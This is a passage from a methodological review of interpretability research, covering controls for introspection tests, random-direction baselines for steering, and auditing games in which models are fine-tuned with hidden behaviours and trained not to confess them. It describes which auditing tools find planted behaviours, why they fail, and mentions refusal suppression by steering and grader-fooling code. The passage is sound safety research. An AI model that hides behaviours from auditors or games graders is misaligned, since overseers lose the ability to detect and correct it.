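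GLM's row in the table complicates the conclusion, because the model reported a change in 38% of trials with a random perturbation and only 4.5% of shams. By the formula above, this gives an AUROC of about 0.67. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B also reported changes more often after random perturbations than after the intended intervention. Ferrara interprets this as a reaction to disturbance in general. The models could be crudely detecting the perturbation, or the perturbation could be making them more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Asking unrelated questions under the same perturbations would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, his null result applies only to the interventions he chose.

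### Controls that fell short

Ferrara acknowledges that he achieved only part of the planned controls. Damage matching worked for Qwen2.5-7B, where the average divergence was 0.231 for the random direction and 0.234 for the intervention. For Mistral, the random direction did about 40% more damage than the intervention (0.080 against 0.057). For the other six models, he used random vectors of a fixed length and did not match them for damage.

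The text-only control was supposed to use the best of three readers: another copy of the same model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on such texts. The main experiments used only the first, which is the weakest. In the version where the model was asked immediately, it had not yet written anything, so the reader saw only the benchmark question.

Ferrara argues that this gap does no harm because no model beat even the weakest reader. But by his own definition, Llama-3.1-8B beat it by 0.500 and Phi-4 by 0.295. These margins equal the two models' rates of reporting a change, so the reader apparently never reported one. A model can beat the reader just by saying "yes" more often, which is the problem the shams were meant to solve, so the null result depends on the shams.

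### Two checks on the null result

As a positive control, Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report changes of this kind, using 400 examples with a change and 400 without. Each change replaced the activations at the first three token positions with a random direction. The model made no mistakes on 100 new directions and 100 shams, which gives the d′ of 5.15. The true miss rate and false-alarm rate could each still be as high as 3%, by the formula for zero false alarms in the opening section.

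This rules out a broken hook, an unreadable answer format and a faulty score. But the fine-tuned model is a very strong canary because it had practised the task. An untrained model might have a weak ability that this prompt does not bring out. Versions fine-tuned on fewer examples would show how weak an ability the test can detect.

The second check tested whether the activations contained any sign of the change. Ferrara trained linear probes on 144 activation vectors, each averaged over the prompt, and tested them on 48 others. At layer 16, the probes distinguished interventions from shams with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. None of 200 probes retrained on shuffled labels did as well in either model. At the later layers he tested, the probes made no errors.

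He reports that the original pass rule for the shuffled labels was wrong. It required the largest deviation from chance among the shuffled probes to stay below 0.1, but that maximum grows with the number of repetitions, so running more repetitions made the test more likely to fail. The largest deviations for the two probes were 0.125 and 0.104 with five repetitions, and 0.229 and 0.208 with 200. The rule should compare each real probe with the distribution of shuffled ones, and both probes pass that test.

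Ferrara concludes from the two checks that the failure lies between the internal state and the answer. The probe results only partly support this, because the probes were trained on labelled examples of altered and unaltered activations, while the model had to judge a single run without information about what its activations would otherwise have been.

### A signal in the confidence but not in the answer

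Qwen2.5-7B's answers reported no change on all 94 readable intervention trials and all 96 readable shams, so they did not distinguish the two conditions. Ferrara also asked for a confidence rating. The average stated confidence was 0.62 after an intervention and 0.86 after a sham, and confidence alone separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723). Unlike the detection score, this result hardly changed when he rescored the unreadable answers.

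The interval is probably too narrow because the calculation treats all 190 answers as independent, though they concern only 24 benchmark questions, each with about four intervention trials and four shams. If the repeated answers were nearly identical, the true interval could be about twice as wide and barely include 0.5. The result was also the largest of eight, and the next largest, for GLM-4-9B, was only 0.571 when scored the same way. Even if the effect is real, a disturbance might lower the model's stated confidence on any subject. Asking for its confidence on unrelated questions would test that.

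*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes earlier work that found a similar mismatch between a model's answers and its activations. Qwen2.5-32B denied that a concept had been injected, but a logit lens, which converts the activations of intermediate layers into provisional predictions, showed a detection signal that weakened in the final layers.

### Asking where the change happened

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes/no question with a choice of 11 answers. The prompt lists ten labelled tokens, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must name the label of that token or answer "none". Its answer is whichever of the 11 options has the highest logit at the first output position. Every answer is therefore readable without a judge model, and the model has no earlier output from which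 it could infer the change.

A general push towards "yes" might make the model name a position, but it would not help the model name the correct one. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Zou and colleagues used digits, letters or number words as labels, in normal or shuffled order, giving six settings.

| Model | Correct position, average of six settings | Correct "none", average | Correct "none", worst setting |
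|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 50.0% |

All three models located the injection far more often than chance. The "none" trials, which had no injection, served as sham controls. With shuffled digits, Llama named a position in 26 of 30 such trials. A named position in that setting is therefore almost no evidence that a change occurred, although Llama still found the correct position in 35.7% of injection trials.

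To test whether an odd word in the list would be enough, the researchers replaced one of the ten tokens in the text with the concept word, without any injection. The models named that position in at most 10.7% of trials. The injection might still make one token stand out, so that the model picks it in answer to any question about the list. Asking the model which token it finds most interesting, with the same injection, would test for this. Zou and colleagues offer indirect evidence against this explanation. When they restored a group of 32 attention heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even though other heads still received information about the position.

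### Why both results can stand

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. It had an AUROC of 0.482 on 56 pairs in Ferrara's experiment, but located 71.6% of injections in the digit setting of Zou and colleagues. Since the model was the same, the difference must come largely from the protocols, which differ in at least three ways.

Zou and colleagues injected directions that represent words, while most of Ferrara's interventions removed or weakened activations and had no content that a model could name. Content seems to matter, because models in the localisation task named positions about as often with random directions of the same length as with no injection. But the random and word directions were not matched for how much they disrupted the models, so part of the difference could be because the random directions disrupted them less.

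In the localisation study, the researchers also searched for favourable conditions. They used separate calibration data to choose the layer and strength that worked best for each model. For Llama, these were the first layer and a vector six times as long as the original activation. They then kept the 300 words that the model located most accurately. All 100 test concepts came from this pool, although the test used new tokens and the concepts had not been used to select the attention heads. The accuracies therefore describe the best concepts, not typical ones. Ferrara used layer 16 for every model and did not select for success.

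Finally, the answer formats differ in sensitivity. Choosing the highest of 11 logits always gives an answer, but in Ferrara's study 29% to 53% of Llama's written answers were unreadable, depending on the condition.

Results from other studies vary in the same way. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections, with no false alarms. It named the concept in only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% when the prompt did not ask about injected thoughts. By contrast, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* found that models did not report injected directions for pain, and Llama detected an anomaly in only one condition.

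These findings are compatible if some open models can report certain strong, meaningful injections but not arbitrary changes to their activations. To test this explanation directly, researchers could repeat Zou and colleagues' injections on Llama, adding damage-matched random directions and unselected concepts.

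## Comparing an intervention's effect with a random one

A large enough change to a model's activations alters its output, whatever the change represents. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes steering chat models by adding the decoder vector of a single SAE feature to the activations. Qwen3-4B refused 95% of the unsafe prompts in one test set when steered with a feature chosen for its link to refusal. Steering with a random feature reduced refusals almost to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. If the researchers had been looking for a feature that suppresses refusal, the random one would have seemed to work.

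A sham trial changes nothing, so the researcher also needs a random intervention of comparable strength. She has to show that the chosen intervention does more than the random one, or does something different.

### Removing frequencies from a network that adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It converts each number a into the sine and cosine of w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113 and k is a frequency. Later layers combine these values into

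cos(w_k(a + b − c))

for every candidate answer c, and add up the results over several frequencies. The cosine is 1 at every frequency if c is correct. For a wrong answer, the cosines differ between frequencies and partly cancel. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the network relies on five.

To test this explanation, Nanda and colleagues rewrote the logits as a sum of waves and removed one frequency at a time. The loss rose significantly when they removed any of the five key frequencies, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

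This comparison does not match the size of the changes. The five frequencies account for about 95% of the variation in the logits, so removing one of them changes the logits far more than removing one of the others. The mismatch is acceptable here because the claim is that the network hardly uses the other frequencies, but it would be a flaw if the claim were about what a particular component means.

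*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) includes a random control for networks that add modulo 31. These networks have 15 frequencies, which the researchers ranked by their strength in the first layer's weights. They then removed either the strongest k or a random k. The accuracies are averages over five training runs, with 20 random draws per network. The last column follows from the arithmetic of random draws.

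| Frequencies removed (k) | Accuracy without the strongest k | Accuracy without a random k | Average number of the strongest k in a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 9.6 |

The random removals also do damage, partly because they include important frequencies. A random set of four contains at least one of the strongest four in 76% of draws. At k = 12 the two conditions remove mostly the same frequencies, so the gap between them shrinks to 0.11. Drawing the random set only from frequencies outside the strongest k would avoid the overlap, but with 15 frequencies this is possible only up to k = 7.

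The gap also depends on how widely a network spreads its computation. The researchers trained other networks with a rule that spreads computation more evenly across neurons. Several checks indicated that these networks used the same algorithm, yet their accuracy was 0.73 after removing the four strongest frequencies and 0.87 after removing four random ones. A small gap can therefore result from a spread-out mechanism even when the explanation is right.

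### Matching the size, the layer and the kind of direction

In steering experiments, the usual random comparison is a random direction of the same length. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, explain why the length should also be set relative to the activations. They add a direction d, scaled to length 1, to the activations h:

h′ = h + c‖h‖d.

With c = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as the activation vector in any model. Many studies instead multiply the unscaled direction by a fixed number. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this produced changes 12% to 27% as long as the activations, with no clear relation to model size. Larger models seemed easier to steer under this method, but the trend disappeared when Wu and colleagues corrected the units, the way they measured the effect, or the choice of layer and strength.

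Their effects also depended strongly on the layer and peaked about 80% of the way through the network. A random direction added at a less sensitive layer would be too weak a control. Strength matters too, because the effect of a concept direction first grew with c and then declined as the added vector degraded the model's output.

Even at the same length and layer, random directions can differ in how much they resemble real activations. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three kinds:

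- **Isotropic** directions are equally likely to point anywhere in activation space, including along dimensions that the network barely uses.
- **Subspace** directions are random combinations of the eight principal components along which the activations vary most.
- **Sign-randomised** directions reuse the data behind the tested direction. That direction is the average difference between paired examples, such as a polite and a rude answer to the same question. The control flips the sign of each difference at random before averaging.

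A random SAE feature can also serve as the control. It resembles the tested feature most closely if it is active about as often and as strongly. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses controls matched in this way. Some researchers match the damage to the model's predictions instead of the vector's length, as Ferrara did for part of his experiments on self-report.

Researchers running ablation experiments also need to choose the replacement values carefully. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues against zeros and averages because they take the model away from its usual range of activations. It recommends inserting the component's activations from another, randomly chosen input, which are realistic but unrelated to the current input. If the researcher ablates both the chosen component and the random one this way, unnatural values can't explain a difference between their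 effects.

### How far steering beats random directions

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested contrastive activation addition, which steers a model using the average difference between paired examples. Across 109 settings, the model's behaviour moved in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 on data not used for tuning (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144). Three controls had effects near zero: random directions of the same length, directions built from shuffled labels, and random directions that disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated prompts to the same degree.

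An average near zero is only weak evidence that random directions have little effect. For small changes, adding a vector and subtracting it have roughly opposite effects, and a random direction is as likely to be one as the other, so the gains and losses would cancel on average even if every direction had a strong effect. The spread of the random effects is more informative. In one comparison, steering exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random directions at 72.5% of the settings. Each percentile came from only 20 directions, so the paper sensibly treats it as a description, not a significance test. A direction no better than random would beat all 20 at about one in 21 settings, or roughly five of the 109.

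The margin can be much smaller when the outcome is performance on a task. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) added language-specific vectors to models solving school mathematics problems in 12 languages. The average score was 65.87 with these vectors and 62.43 with random vectors of the same length. The language vectors did better in 10 of the 12 languages, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time if each language were an independent coin toss. On a second task, the random vectors all had length 1 instead of matching the language vectors' length, so any difference in scores could come from direction, length, or both.

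Finding that a direction has a larger effect than random directions doesn't establish what it represents. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering directions with five random vectors of matched length under different ways of labelling the answers. The average standardised advantage over random was 4.94 with the original labels and 0.00 with reversed labels. A direction that represented an answer's meaning should have kept its advantage whichever label the answer had. The zero could be an average of positive effects in some models and negative effects in others, but either way, the large advantage with the original labels did not establish the intended interpretation.

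### Matching the size of the search

Researchers often test thousands of candidates and report the best one. A fair baseline must then be the best of equally many random candidates. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, none related to the concept of interest, and their scores follow a standard normal distribution. The highest score will average about 3.9, far above the usual single-test threshold of 1.96.

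If the N scores are independent, the chance that all of them stay below x is Φ(x)ᴺ, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single score is below x. Setting this chance to 95% for N = 10,000 gives a threshold of 4.4. A score of 3.9 would be overwhelming evidence for a feature chosen in advance, but it is a typical best score from a search over 10,000 features when none has a real effect.

A random baseline does not solve the problem if it contains fewer directions than the number of features the researcher searched. Suppose she compares the best of her 10,000 features with 500 random directions, and all the scores follow the same distribution. Each of the 10,500 candidates is then equally likely to have the highest score, so her best feature will beat every random direction with probability 10,000/10,500, or about 95%, even though her features score no better than random directions on average.

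To build a search-matched null, the researcher shuffles the concept labels, scores all 10,000 features again, records only the highest score, and repeats this many times. She then ranks the real best score among the shuffled ones, using the same formula as for probes on randomised networks. Shuffling only the labels also preserves the overlap between features. If many features are nearly identical, the search has fewer than 10,000 independent chances to succeed, and a threshold of 4.4 would be too strict.

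The search includes every choice the researcher made based on the results. Trying 10,000 features at 12 layers and five strengths gives 600,000 combinations, and the highest of that many independent scores averages about 4.8. If she tunes the layer and strength for her own direction, she also has to tune them for the random directions.

A solution that takes less compute is to choose the candidate on one part of the data and test it on another, where it is the only candidate. Wu and colleagues did this for neurons that seemed to respond to a single concept. In one representative model, the separation between the concept and other inputs, measured by d′, was about 6 on the selection data and about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the chosen neurons did worse on new data than neurons chosen in the same way for made-up concepts.

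Comparing every score with the best random one guards against even a single false finding, which can be too strict when a researcher wants a list of promising features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) instead limits the expected share of false findings. It gives each SAE latent an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection to the label except through them. The number of copies that beat their originals by a given margin estimates how many originals beat their copies by that margin through luck.

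Enkhbayar applied this to sentiment classification, using 512 frequently active latents from Pythia-70M. With a target of at most 10% false findings, the method kept 129 latents, of which about 13 could be expected to be false. The guarantee depends on the copies imitating the latents correctly. He built the copies by treating the latents as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation because their values are often exactly zero.

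### Paraphrases as a baseline for prompts

Changes to a prompt need the same kind of comparison. To test for bias, researchers often change one detail, such as a patient's gender, and count how often the model's answer changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran this test on DeepSeek-R1 with 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, or about seven fewer.

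A paraphrase used as a control must also change about as much of the text as the edit does. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of the answers, while those that changed 60% altered 14%. They therefore had a language model write paraphrases that changed nearly the same share of tokens as the edit under test.

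Yang and colleagues used this baseline to re-examine MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions that an earlier study had used to argue that gender and writing style influence models' treatment decisions. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three medical questions, two Llama models and five measures of change. Only five tests were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for more expressive language in the smaller model and none for gender. The tests are not independent, because the five measures describe the same answers.

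They also tried a weaker baseline, the variation in a model's answers when it receives the same prompt repeatedly. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than this variation. In 12 of those 14, the edit's effect was no larger than the effect of paraphrasing, so most of the apparent sensitivity to the edited detail was sensitivity to wording.

As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more often than with paraphrases. As a negative control, they raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question. In the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046).

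### Comparisons that hide real effects

Asking directly about gender is a very strong canary. Yang and colleagues also tested a subtler effect by asking Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by 0.61. In the larger model, however, gender swaps changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did, because few answers were close enough to the boundary to flip. An effect this small could easily go unnoticed in 100 patient descriptions, so the MedPerturb result doesn't establish that gender has no influence.

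Counting changed answers also ignores their direction. If a gender swap always led to less treatment, while paraphrases led to more or less treatment equally often, both could change the same number of answers, but only the gender swap would show a bias. Yang and colleagues recommend a regression that estimates the direction whenever the researcher has a directional hypothesis.

A control can also contain the effect it is supposed to exclude, as the random sets of frequencies did. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a patient description may change its emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. The model's answer may then change for a good reason, which makes the baseline too high.

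The sign-randomised directions in *SteerCheck* carry a similar risk, because they can remain aligned with the direction under test. Suppose that each difference between paired examples is a shared vector μ plus noise of the same length as μ. Random signs shrink both μ and the noise in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, so using more pairs does not remove μ from the result. After the researcher rescales the result to the original length, half of these "random" directions have a cosine similarity with μ above 0.56 or below −0.56. If the effect is proportional to the similarity, the 97.5th percentile of their effects is about 89% of the effect of μ. A real steering direction could then pass only narrowly. *SteerCheck* preregistered this control as the strongest of the three, and cautions that the overlap alone does not prove it invalid.

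Matching the disruption caused by the two interventions can also make the random direction too strong. A successful intervention changes the model's predictions on the prompts it is meant to affect, so a researcher who matches the total change on those prompts must strengthen the random direction to match the intended effect too. *How Far Can You Steer?* avoids this by matching the disruption only on unrelated prompts.

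## Auditing tools tested on models with planted behaviours

Most of the controls so far test a single measurement, such as a probe's accuracy or the effect of a steering direction. An auditor has the broader task of finding out what is unusual about a model without knowing what to look for. Researchers test tools for this task with auditing games. They fine-tune a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors try to identify it with and without the tools. The planted behaviour is the canary, the auditors' results without the tools are the baseline, and an unmodified model can serve as a negative control.

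### Success rates by tool

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, an auditing game that uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Half of the models learned their behaviour from chats that demonstrate it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. These models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

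The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model over many turns and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a second language model judged any of the guesses correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text without chat formatting, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
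| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening words are fixed, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not examine activations. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34%. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any group of models. Some tools produced relevant evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent, which used them too rarely, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a guess.

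The way the researchers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Continuing raw text succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, but in only about 31% (calculated by subtraction) on models trained on demonstrations. Success also varied between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With just 14 behaviours, a gap of a few percentage points between two tools could easily reverse if different behaviours were chosen.

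All these rates measure sensitivity. Sheshadri and colleagues also recorded how often unmodified Llama shows each behaviour, which confirms that the training planted something but does not give the auditor's false-alarm rate. Measuring that rate would require having the agent audit unmodified Llama with the option of reporting that it found nothing. In this game the agent is told to identify a planted behaviour, and with ten guesses it may name a common one, such as flattery, by luck. The comparison with the chat-only agent partly corrects for lucky guesses, since both agents make ten.

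### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A planted behaviour may be easy to find because of how researchers planted it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that fine-tuning on one narrow topic changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two models for each of the first five tokens:

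δ̄ⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before fine-tuning),

where hⱼ is the activation vector at position j. If fine-tuning had affected only the model's responses to the topic, these averages should contain little information about it.

Minder and colleagues read a difference by inserting it into a prompt that normally makes the model repeat a token and recording which tokens the model predicted instead. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the model. They also added the difference to the activations while the model answered unrelated requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. With the difference added, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

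They then gave both kinds of result to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning for 33 models. The agent identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the models using these results and five queries. An agent with 50 queries but no access to the differences did so for 39%. The first agent gave a detailed description, graded at least 4 out of 5, for 30% of the models, and the second did so for 1%.

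Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example concerns the same topic, a model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. They tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ̄ with its value in the original model. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose, and in two of three models the loss on ordinary text fell. As a control, they used differences between the activations at two randomly chosen tokens instead of completely random directions. Replacing the component along these differences mostly had little effect.

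Broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns a base model into a chat model, left little or no trace. A tool that finds planted behaviours might therefore be detecting a side effect of narrow training that natural behaviours lack. Minder and colleagues suggest mixing as much unrelated text into the training data as possible while preserving the planted behaviour. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the topic weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. However, the models also learned the planted facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, which may partly explain the weaker traces.

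### Natural behaviours with known answers

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. The causes of such behaviours are not known in advance, so the researchers built CHIVE, a pipeline that investigates them by editing prompts. A language model reads 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and looks for unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

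For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the agent changed only those names, to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 responses.

CHIVE turns each selected edit into a claim that the edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. With 30 responses per prompt, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a 50-point change. The false claims are demanding negative controls because each describes an edit that the agent thought might matter.

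A predictor based on Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversation and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Other versions of the predictor could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of a single activation vector.
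- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features with their labels.

Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games on fine-tuned models. They allowed only tools that read activations, since a predictor that could edit the prompt or steer the model could simply run the experiment. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma and includes results with two other predictors.

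| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool beat the transcript alone with any predictor, and none helped on a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Treating the claims as independent gives each AUROC for Opus a standard error of about 0.012, so an improvement of more than about 0.03 is unlikely. All four authors had helped develop activation oracles, so they were probably not biased against the tools.

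### Why the tools did not help

Poor use of the tools could have produced the same null result. Karvonen and colleagues therefore varied the number of calls and token positions, and had another model optimise the prompts and settings overnight. For short conversations, they also gave the predictor the autoencoder's description of every token, but none of these changes helped.

The tools did influence the predictor, changing between 8% and 16% of Opus's answers, mostly towards predicting no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false claims, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

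In one case, Gemma entered "xqc" as the name of a channel on Twitch, a streaming site, after copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, of whom xqc is one, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The predictor had correctly identified the source of the name when it worked without the descriptions.

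The tools usually described both the edited detail and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. For the natural-language autoencoder, a judge model found an explicit statement that the detail caused the behaviour in only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of this link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

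Planted behaviours often appear in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt. For example, if researchers have trained a model to play a guessing game without revealing a secret word, an auditor can list the concepts active at the start of its answer and pick one that nobody has mentioned. The behaviours that CHIVE finds, by contrast, usually depend on a detail of the prompt, which anyone who reads the transcript can see.

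Some defenders of these tools argue that the tools can usefully suggest explanations, even if they cannot confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of an odd behaviour. They gave two Claude models a description of each behaviour without its cause. In every case, both models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

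The null result may mean that the activations contain the causal connection in a form that current tools miss, or that finding it requires access to the model's weights or circuits. Tools that intervene on the model could also do better. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some edits may be unpredictable until someone runs them. A useful positive control would present CHIVE's own explanation as tool output and measure how much the predictor improves.

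In a blog post of the same title, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of these behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations. They still recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive. They note that most case studies in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, lack a transcript-only comparison, so readers cannot tell how much the tools contributed.

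### Finding the side effects of a change

Developers who edit or retrain a model may change behaviours they did not intend to. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that compares the original and the changed model. It groups prompts by topic and collects responses from both models. For each group, a language model reads about 20 responses from each of the two models and writes a hypothesis about how they differ. Another language model uses this hypothesis to score new responses without being told which model wrote them. The hypothesis can pass only if the scores separate the two models better than chance.

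Because the pipeline tests up to 135 hypotheses at once, Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Like Enkhbayar's knockoffs, it limits the expected share of false findings to a chosen level q, here 5%. It sorts the M p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/M)q,

and accepts the i hypotheses with the lowest p-values. With 135 hypotheses, a single finding needs a p-value below about 0.0004. If 100 hypotheses pass, the limit for the last of them is 0.037.

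As a positive control, the researchers prompted a model to answer as one of 36 personas, such as a person interested in art or in acquiring power. They compared it with the same model without the persona, using prompts on the 35 other themes, and ran the test four times per persona. In all 144 runs, a judge model found at least one hypothesis that described the persona. This criterion is lenient, because a judge with a 5% false-positive rate would report at least one match among 35 hypotheses in 83% of runs. On average, 65% of the themes revealed the persona, which is a more informative result. This share ranged from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights to 88% for a desire to influence the world.

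The closest case to a negative control was a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 hypotheses passed in any of three runs. On a set of sentence completions, an average of 10 out of 50 passed, mostly because the fine-tuned model gave vaguer and less accurate answers. Since the fine-tuning had these side effects, it could also have changed the answers to the personality and values prompts by too little to detect. A single hypothesis needed an AUROC of about 0.60 to pass on those prompts.

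Comparing a model with an identical copy would be a stricter control, because every finding would be false. It would also need more than three runs, because three runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 63%, by the formula for zero false alarms in the opening section.

### Matching the strength and form of natural effects

The planted personas were much easier to detect than the side effects of real changes. Hypotheses about the personas averaged an AUROC of 0.94, compared with averages of 0.58 to 0.74 for the real changes. Detecting the personas is therefore weak evidence that the pipeline can detect subtle effects. When Pope and colleagues tried two other models as scorers, the average number of hypotheses that passed for one real change, an edit to ten facts, fell from 29 to 14 with one scorer and 17 with the other.

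In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. With one exception, the rates were within six percentage points of a reference model's rate. Four interpretability tools, including activation oracles and steering, still revealed the quirk much more readily in some models than in others.

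No training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to audit. The most realistic method worked the quirk into the data for an existing training stage instead of adding a separate round of fine-tuning afterwards, and it often produced quirks that were harder to find. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's responses were generally even harder to audit. All the models had only about a billion parameters, so the differences may not be the same size in larger models.

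A tool's success rate on planted behaviours can be an upper limit on its success rate with natural ones only if the planted ones are at least as easy to find, and a good estimate only if the two are similar in strength and form. The same caution applies to compiled networks with known circuits and to training canaries chosen because models memorise them easily. Making a canary harder to find does not necessarily make it realistic, since the quirk may be hidden in a way that ordinary training would never produce. Researchers can learn more by planting the same behaviour in several ways and reporting the tool's success rate on each. Even the lowest of these rates may be too optimistic, so they also need to test the tool on natural behaviours, using prompt edits like CHIVE's to establish the correct answers.
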